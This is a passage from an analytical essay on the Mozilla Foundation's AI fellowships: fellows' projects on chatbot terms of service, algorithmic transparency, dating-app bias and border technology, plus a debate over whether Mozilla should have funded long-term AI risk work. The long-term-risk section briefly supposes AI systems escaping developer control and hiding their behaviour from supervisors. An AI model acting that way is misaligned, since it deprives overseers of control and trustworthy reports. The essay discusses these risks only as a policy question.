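| Co-constitution | Draft the agreement with affected communities and pay them for their work | Involving likely users from the chatbot's design through to its monitoring |
| Addressing friction | Bring disagreements and failures into the open, and slow users down where this protects them | Self-care reminders and warnings about who receives a user's data |
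| Refusal | Let people opt out or contest parts of the system at any time | How user feedback should change the chatbot, and what data the police should receive |
| Complaint | Let people report harm, including to independent outsiders | A clear process for confirming, acknowledging and following up on reports |
| Disclosure-centered mediation | Admit errors, apologize and settle disputes through a neutral mediator | Telling users that the chatbot is a machine, and offering contact with local social workers |

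These are sensible ideas, but Kwanele could adopt most of them without negotiating with anyone. Neither account of the workshop includes an agreement that users helped write. Rakova's team also recruited participants for their expertise in AI, so the workshop was a weak test of whether the people who would rely on such a chatbot could negotiate its terms.

Kwanele, now called Grit, asked more than 800 people how they used technology to talk about violence and what stopped them from seeking help, according to BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*. People wanted the chatbot, Zuzi, to be like an aunt. Gender Links' *SA* describes a workshop that Grit held with sex workers while developing Zuzi. Shortly before Zuzi's launch, Grit's app, whose backers included Mozilla, had 13,000 users and received about 10,000 requests for help in a single month. These figures measure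 demand for the app and don't show that Rakova's framework improved it.

Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC that she worried when chatbots gave women "very confident answers to their legal problems". Rakova's framework would require Grit to tell users that they were talking to a machine and to apologize for its mistakes, but neither requirement would prevent someone from acting on bad legal advice.

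Grit exists to help its users, so it has good reason to listen to them. A large platform has less reason to give up the power to set its own terms. Rakova and colleagues cited an experiment in which people took an active interest in a contract when they could change even one term. This suggests that users would welcome a chance to negotiate, but it doesn't show that companies would offer one. In the Mozilla Foundation's introductory post, *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova called the framework "a provocation" and hoped that developers would apply it locally. Ruhaak had suggested that users negotiate license agreements collectively, and a data trust could in theory bargain for the users of a big platform, but it would face the legal obstacles that Funke identified.

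An earlier version of the framework, *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Ma and Shelby, 2022), put more emphasis on technical checks. Its example was a fictional company, MetaForest, whose AI estimated how many carbon credits landowners could sell. Software would automatically check each estimate against the agreement, and farmers could report estimates they thought unfair. By 2023, the framework's five parts no longer included this kind of verification. The Mozilla Foundation had also announced that Rakova would build an open source tool called Computational Terms of Service, but the main practical aid in the 2023 article is a set of questions for companies to discuss.

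### Sinha's standard for automated decisions

In *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency I*, Sinha argued that government is a good model for thinking about AI because both make decisions through complex systems and delegated authority. People cannot negotiate terms with a welfare office, but the law can require it to explain its decisions. Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, could similarly help define how much explanation people should get from an automated system.

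Sinha called the standard "post facto adequation". As the Mozilla Foundation summarized it, public bodies must record justifications for their decisions. A reviewer can judge after the fact whether the justifications are adequate.

A case from the Indian state of Jharkhand shows what this could change. *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports that Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl, starved to death in 2017 after the authorities canceled her family's ration card because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. A computer flagged a mismatch and the family's status changed in a database without any official considering the case.

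Under Sinha's standard, the food authority would have to record why it had canceled this family's card. "The system found a mismatch" explains how the cancellation happened but doesn't justify it. The authority would have to cite the rule that made a missing link grounds for stopping food aid and show what it had done to rule out an error. If it couldn't, a court could overturn the decision without inspecting the software.

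A review afterwards would still come too late for a family that had run out of food. Chaudhary called for a right to human decision-making, which could prevent this harm if an official had to look at the case before the grain stopped. Requiring a written justification would complement this right by making it harder for the official to approve whatever the computer proposed.

A more complex system, such as a machine learning model, may weigh hundreds of factors, and an official can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with the result. Sinha's standard would protect people only if reviewers could test the stated reason, for instance by checking whether the system treats similar families the same way. Agencies would then have to keep records of their data and models as well as their reasons.

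Sinha also wanted to extend the approach to businesses. In the last of three essays, the Mozilla Foundation's *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency, Part III*, Sinha conceded that the arguments for making the state explain itself don't automatically apply to private banks, insurers or hospitals, but looked at principles that could still carry over, including the duty to give reasons.

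The essay came out in February 2024, and it is unclear whether any court or regulator has adopted the standard. India's Supreme Court has cited Sinha's research approvingly, but almost certainly not this essay, because the Mozilla Foundation mentioned the citation in a profile that described the publication on adequation as still in progress.

Neema Iyer wanted the public to have a say before governments introduced digital ID programs. In response to programs that African governments had adopted without consultation, Iyer planned a practical guide to help public institutions and civil society groups handle citizens' data responsibly (Mozilla Foundation).

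### Williams and dating apps

Williams studied racial discrimination on dating apps, which many people regard as personal taste. A dating app has to choose which profiles to show first. If it learns from users' past behavior and many users reject Black women, it may show Black women's profiles less often, even without a record of anyone's race. These women then get fewer chances to be liked, which can make them appear even less popular in the app's data.

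In *Not My Type: Automating Sexual Racism in Online Dating* (2024), Williams argued that dating apps perpetuate racial discrimination. When the Mozilla Foundation announced the project, it said the book would combine an analysis of racialized beliefs about dating with people's experiences of bias on the apps.

Personal accounts are good evidence of what using these apps is like, but much weaker evidence of how the apps rank people. A Black woman who gets few matches can't tell whether the app showed her profile to only a few people, which would point to the ranking, or whether many people saw it and rejected it, which would point to other users. The ranking and users' choices can also reinforce each other.

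To separate the effect of the app's ranking from that of users' choices, researchers would need the companies' records of how often each profile appeared, who saw it and how many of those people liked it. If two groups received the same share of likes from people who saw them, but the app showed one group half as often, the ranking would be creating a disadvantage that users' choices couldn't explain. Researchers would also need to know what information the system used, since photographs, location and past matches can all stand in for race.

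Outsiders can uncover some kinds of unequal treatment without such records. Mozilla had reported in 2022 that Tinder charged some subscribers up to five times as much as others for the same service. Customers can compare prices, but they aren't told who never saw their profile.

Williams's remedy was algorithmic reparation, which could mean adjusting a system or getting rid of it. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Williams developed and tested best practices for technology companies and ran workshops on the idea. Mozilla did not name any dating company that had adopted these practices. A company that tried couldn't easily check whether it treats racial groups equally without collecting or guessing its users' race, which is itself sensitive information.

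### Molnar and AI at borders

Molnar's work on people crossing borders, who can't delete an app or choose another provider, fell outside the white paper's consumer focus. Molnar had already coauthored *Bots at the Gate*, a report on automated decisions in Canada's immigration and refugee system. According to Mozilla, Molnar planned to do new research at European Digital Rights, then produce legal education materials and rules for migration technology.

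The main result was *Technological Testing Grounds*, which came out in November 2020, after the fellowship had ended. Molnar drew on interviews with refugees and other people on the move, and argued that governments were testing risky technologies on them, such as AI lie detectors. Interviews like these can reveal harms that officials overlook or don't report, but researchers would need the authorities' own records to measure how often a system makes mistakes.

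Five months later, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The draft classed lie detectors and tools for assessing asylum applications as high-risk when authorities use them in migration, which means they must meet extra requirements. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept both in that category. Molnar's report could have had some influence, but many organizations were lobbying the Commission, and a draft law takes much longer than five months to prepare. European Digital Rights and its allies wanted the EU to ban some of these uses, including lie detectors, but the law only regulates them.

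In Brazil, Lori Regattieri helped lead a campaign to rein in social media recommendation systems that spread climate falsehoods, and met with policymakers about a bill on internet freedom, responsibility and transparency (Mozilla Foundation).

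## The criticism over long-term risk, and what followed the program

All of these projects dealt with harms to people from AI systems already in use, rather than with long-term risk, the danger that much more capable AI causes a catastrophe, including through loss of human control. Whether Mozilla should have funded work on long-term risk depends on what its money could have achieved there and on how much the work it did fund helps with both problems.

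### What Mozilla left out

Of the eight challenges in the 2020 white paper, safety and security came closest to long-term risk. But Mozilla meant attacks by "bad actors", and no bad actor is needed for an AI system to escape its developers' control. In the paper's conclusion, the Mozilla Foundation urged readers to consider collective harms as well as individual ones, but didn't mention catastrophe, which would be a collective harm. It promised to work on data governance, consumer campaigns, its own products and building a bigger movement.

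The senior fellows' subjects were similar. Mozilla lists 12 of them for 2022 to 2025, with a line on each project.

| Main subject | Fellows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a say over AI, and what companies and governments must explain | Sinha, Rakova, Geurkink, McNealy, Shilongo | 5 |
| Discrimination in datasets, apps and automated decisions | Birhane, Williams, Silva | 3 |
| Online advertising, abuse of women online and bodily integrity | Purdon, Iyer, Keserű | 3 |
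| Climate justice | Regattieri | 1 |
| Loss of control or another AI catastrophe | None | 0 |

Several projects would fit in more than one row, but none could reasonably go in the last row. At least one project also changed. Mozilla Foundation's *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Help Fuel the Movement* announced that Iyer would write guidance for organizations that want to pool data, while the later list describes a project on redress for online violence against women in Africa.

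It is unclear whether anyone applied to work on long-term risk in 2022. Mozilla didn't ask for such work in its 2024 call for Senior Fellows. It suggested seven questions, on subjects such as consumer technology, datasets, public services, labor rights and open source, and gave preference to projects with a clear link to social justice. The closest topic to catastrophic risk was "AI enabled warfare", an example under a question about legislation.

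### The argument for funding long-term risk

The general argument is familiar from effective altruism, a movement that compares causes by how serious a problem is, how neglected it is and how much good extra money would do. Applied to Mozilla, it would run as follows:

1. Money for work on the dangers of AI was scarce, so each fellowship on one danger left less for the others.
2. Catastrophic risk was extremely serious, and funders were neglecting it.
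3. A funder of Mozilla's size and reputation could have made a difference.

The first premise is true but doesn't favor either side, because groups working on present harms were short of money too. Mozilla also had some choice in what to fund, since it was spending $20 million or more a year on movement building (Mozilla 2020). At the 2024 stipend, a two-year post on long-term risk would have cost $200,000 plus supplements. A critic therefore only has to show that one such post would have done more good than the least useful of the 12 projects, not that Mozilla should have abandoned work on present harms.

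The second premise is harder to judge. Long-term risk already had specialized funders, notably Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Those funders were unlikely to pay for a campaign on climate falsehoods in Brazil or a study of racism on dating apps, so some division of labor made sense. But they may still have been spending too little on long-term risk for the size of the problem.

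The third premise is the weakest if it means technical research on controlling advanced AI. Mozilla knew the web, consumer campaigns and digital rights groups, but had no obvious advantage in picking researchers for that work. It was much better placed to fund someone who could bring those groups into debates about advanced AI, or work out what outside auditors would need in order to test it.

### How Mozilla and its fellows replied

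Surman's objection was mainly about priorities. He told Matsakis (2023), in *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*, that the big thing to worry about was the imbalance between people's interests and those of platforms, "much more than the fear of god-like AI". His immediate concern was that a few companies had too much power. In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) also worried about bias, convincing lies and monopolies.

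Birhane and Raji turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in "ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap", which WIRED published nine days after ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. The Mozilla Foundation said the article was about the need for accountability when companies deploy these models.

The case for putting such problems first was that they were documented. Birhane could count hateful captions, and Molnar could interview refugees. In 2022 anyone worried about losing control of AI had to rely much more on argument, which made it harder to tell whether a project was succeeding. This is a good reason for a small funder to focus on present harms, but if a danger can be documented only once it has become a disaster, a funder that waits for documentation will be too late to prevent it.

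A second reply was that talk of distant risk can benefit the companies. In November 2023, a week after the British government's AI Safety Summit, Surman and Camille François, a specialist in digital harms, published Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*. They rejected a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear". They accepted that AI also had longer-term risks and welcomed President Biden's executive order for addressing both these and present risks. But they objected that some people were using fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI, which anyone can download, use and modify. They also opposed licenses for large language models, quoting the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks".

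The suspicion is still common among groups that fund similar work. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), an announcement of nine journalists who will investigate AI, accuses Big Tech of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

A company can profit from rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which is a reason to oppose those rules but doesn't show whether the danger is real. Mozilla could have opposed licensing and still paid someone to study loss of control. Surman had given a reason to do so in ITPro's *Inside Mozilla’s mission to champion 'trustworthy' AI development*, where he credited OpenAI with being honest about the risks of generative AI but asked whether "the people creating the risks" could do enough to reduce them. If they can't, independent funders are needed for long-term risk at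 least as much as for bias.

### Whether one approach can serve both

Mozilla's most ambitious reply was that it didn't have to choose between present harms and long-term risk. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a February 2024 status report, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues called themselves "AI realists" dedicated to solving present harms such as bias, discrimination and job loss. They believed that tackling today's problems with openness and transparency would reduce "both everyday and catastrophic risks". If they were right, most of the criticism fails, because money spent on present harms would also protect against catastrophe.

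Some of the work does apply to long-term risk. A law that lets outsiders inspect a company's data and models would help people look for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities. Surman and Draief mentioned a team developing ways to tell when AI is "hallucinating or being deceitful". Deceit matters to a user who wants a correct answer, and it would matter far more if a system hid its behavior from the people supervising it. But a tool that catches false statements about the world won't necessarily catch a system that conceals what it is doing.

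The case for openness is more mixed when it means releasing the model itself. Outsiders can study an open model without asking permission, and small companies can build on it. But a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Surman and colleagues answered that bad actors can abuse closed models too. That is true, but a closed model's developer can cut off those users or repair the model for everyone at once.

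In *Mozilla President*, an opinion piece from June 2026, Surman still gave priority to control of AI's infrastructure and to the values built into it. The main example was the US government's decision to suspend access to Mythos, an Anthropic model. That decision had unnerved governments and companies in other countries. Such a suspension threatens a Canadian hospital that depends on a foreign model, but for someone who fears that a model is too dangerous to use, the ability to suspend it is a safeguard that open release removes. Surman wrote that letting anyone "look under the hood" can make AI safe and accountable by design, but inspection alone doesn't stop anyone from using a dangerous model.

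The methods for auditing present harms only partly apply to long-term risk. Anyone with an internet connection can ask a chatbot about polling places and check the answers. But outsiders can't watch a company test an unreleased model, and may not learn of dangerous behavior unless the company discloses it. The scraping tools and donated data that Mozilla helped pay for are of little use in studying such models. Legal rights of access would help in both cases, so the fellows' policy work on access is probably more useful against long-term risk than their software.

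Mozilla had good reason in 2020 to spend most of its money on harms that its fellows could document. It had less reason to devote every senior post to those harms, since one post on long-term risk would have cost little and could have tested its "both everyday and catastrophic" claim. The case for such a post has grown stronger as AI has become more capable.

### The 2024 call for Senior Fellows

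Mozilla didn't change course after the program. On March 28, 2024, it opened a call for up to ten new Senior Fellows with two-year terms (Mozilla Foundation, *Seeking Bold Public Interest Technologists*, 2024). Full proposals were due May 6. In April, Ogar's *Mozilla Senior Fellowship Program 2024 ($100,000 stipend)* (2024) gave a September start, but the date later moved to November.

Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing the Judges for Mozilla's 2024 Senior Fellow Cohort* named four outside reviewers, whose independence was supposed to add objectivity. Three had ties to Mozilla or its funders. Regattieri was a former Senior Fellow, François had written the "third way" essay with Surman, and Otto Saki worked for the Ford Foundation, which had backed Mozilla's embedded fellowships. The fourth, Elizabeth Eagen, worked at a Cornell University laboratory that works with affected communities to study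 technology's effects. Mozilla staff also reviewed proposals and conducted the interviews. The panel still offered some protection against the favoritism that earlier fellows had suspected, but it was unlikely to question the program's priorities.

Mozilla probably did appoint some of the new fellows. In August 2025, Mozilla Foundation's *People-powered action* listed 17 fellows for 2025, but by late July 2026, its *Supporting tech's next leaders* listed only 11 for 2025. The six missing were Christo Buschek, Esra'a Al Shafei, Louis Barclay, Paz Peña, Roya Pakzad and Kapoor, the critic of licensing whom Surman and François had quoted. *Roya Pakzad*, a profile on the staff directory site The Org, gives Pakzad's title as Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI and describes a platform that would let civil society groups evaluate AI, particularly in different languages.

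The six may therefore be the senior cohort, but they would then have dropped off the list before two years were up. At least four of the 11 who remained belonged to the separate Tech and Society track. Mozilla Foundation's *2024-2026 Cohort* includes Angela Chukunzira and Priya Goswami, and the foundation's *Introducing 2024 Tech and Society Fellowship Cohort* names Marcelle Chagas do Monte and Thiane Neves Barros.

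The foundation was changing at the same time. Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era* announced that Nabiha Syed would take over all philanthropy and advocacy, while Surman became full-time president. The foundation cut jobs in late 2024, around the time the new fellows were due to start, but it is unclear how much this affected the fellowships. Mozilla Foundation's *Was wir finanzieren*, a page on its funding, lists two related programs as past programs: the Data Futures Lab, where Ruhaak had worked, and the Technology Fund, which had paid for the audit tools.

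Under Syed, Mozilla continued to stress present harms. In November 2025 the Mozilla Foundation (2025) announced $1 million in awards for projects on AI and democracy. Ten projects would each receive $50,000, and two finalists would each receive another $250,000. Syed said of AI-generated propaganda, opaque algorithms and faked evidence, "These aren't hypothetical risks".

### The 2026 fellowships

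For 2026, Mozilla combined the two older models in one program of up to ten fellows. Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offered embedded fellows $100,000 each (a $75,000 stipend and a $25,000 project budget). Independent fellows, who needed a stronger record, would each get $125,000, including a $100,000 stipend. People could nominate themselves or others between November 9, 2025 and January 30, 2026.

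The new terms address some of the old complaints. Each of the seven host organizations had to describe a specific problem for its fellow to work on, which should make it harder to treat the fellow as spare staff. Mozilla also published five criteria for judging candidates: the project, values, impact, leadership and fit with the track. But projects had to be feasible in 12 months, which looks like a step backward, since earlier fellows had asked for two years.

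AI also became less central. Mozilla named six focus areas: privacy, auditing AI systems, climate justice, protecting creators, community control of data and open infrastructure. Of the seven hosts, only Baraza Media Lab in Kenya asked for someone to study the effects of AI on African storytelling and journalism. The Arab Reform Initiative wanted research on who owns surveillance systems in the Middle East and North Africa, Bellingcat wanted to know whether online investigation tools put their users at risk, and the Unitary Foundation wanted help with quantum computing software.

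Long-term risk was not among the six areas, though Mozilla accepted nominations outside them and an auditor could in principle examine dangerous capabilities. Mozilla had promised to announce the appointments in June 2026, but in late July its fellowship page still named only the 2025 fellows. It is unclear who the new fellows are or whether any work on long-term risk.

### Where the fellows went next

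Several former fellows went on to work related to what Mozilla had funded. Geurkink became the first executive director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in January 2024, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The post fits Geurkink's fellowship work on data donation, because independent researchers depend on data that companies would prefer to keep. Regattieri became strategic manager at the Climate and Land Use Alliance and continued to work on climate justice.

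Others remained at Mozilla or came back. Birhane was among the staff who reviewed the 2024 applications. Shilongo, a policy fellow from 2023, later helped send an open letter on AI policy to the African Union and wrote in August 2024 about what its signatories had learned. Shilongo was a fellow again in 2025.
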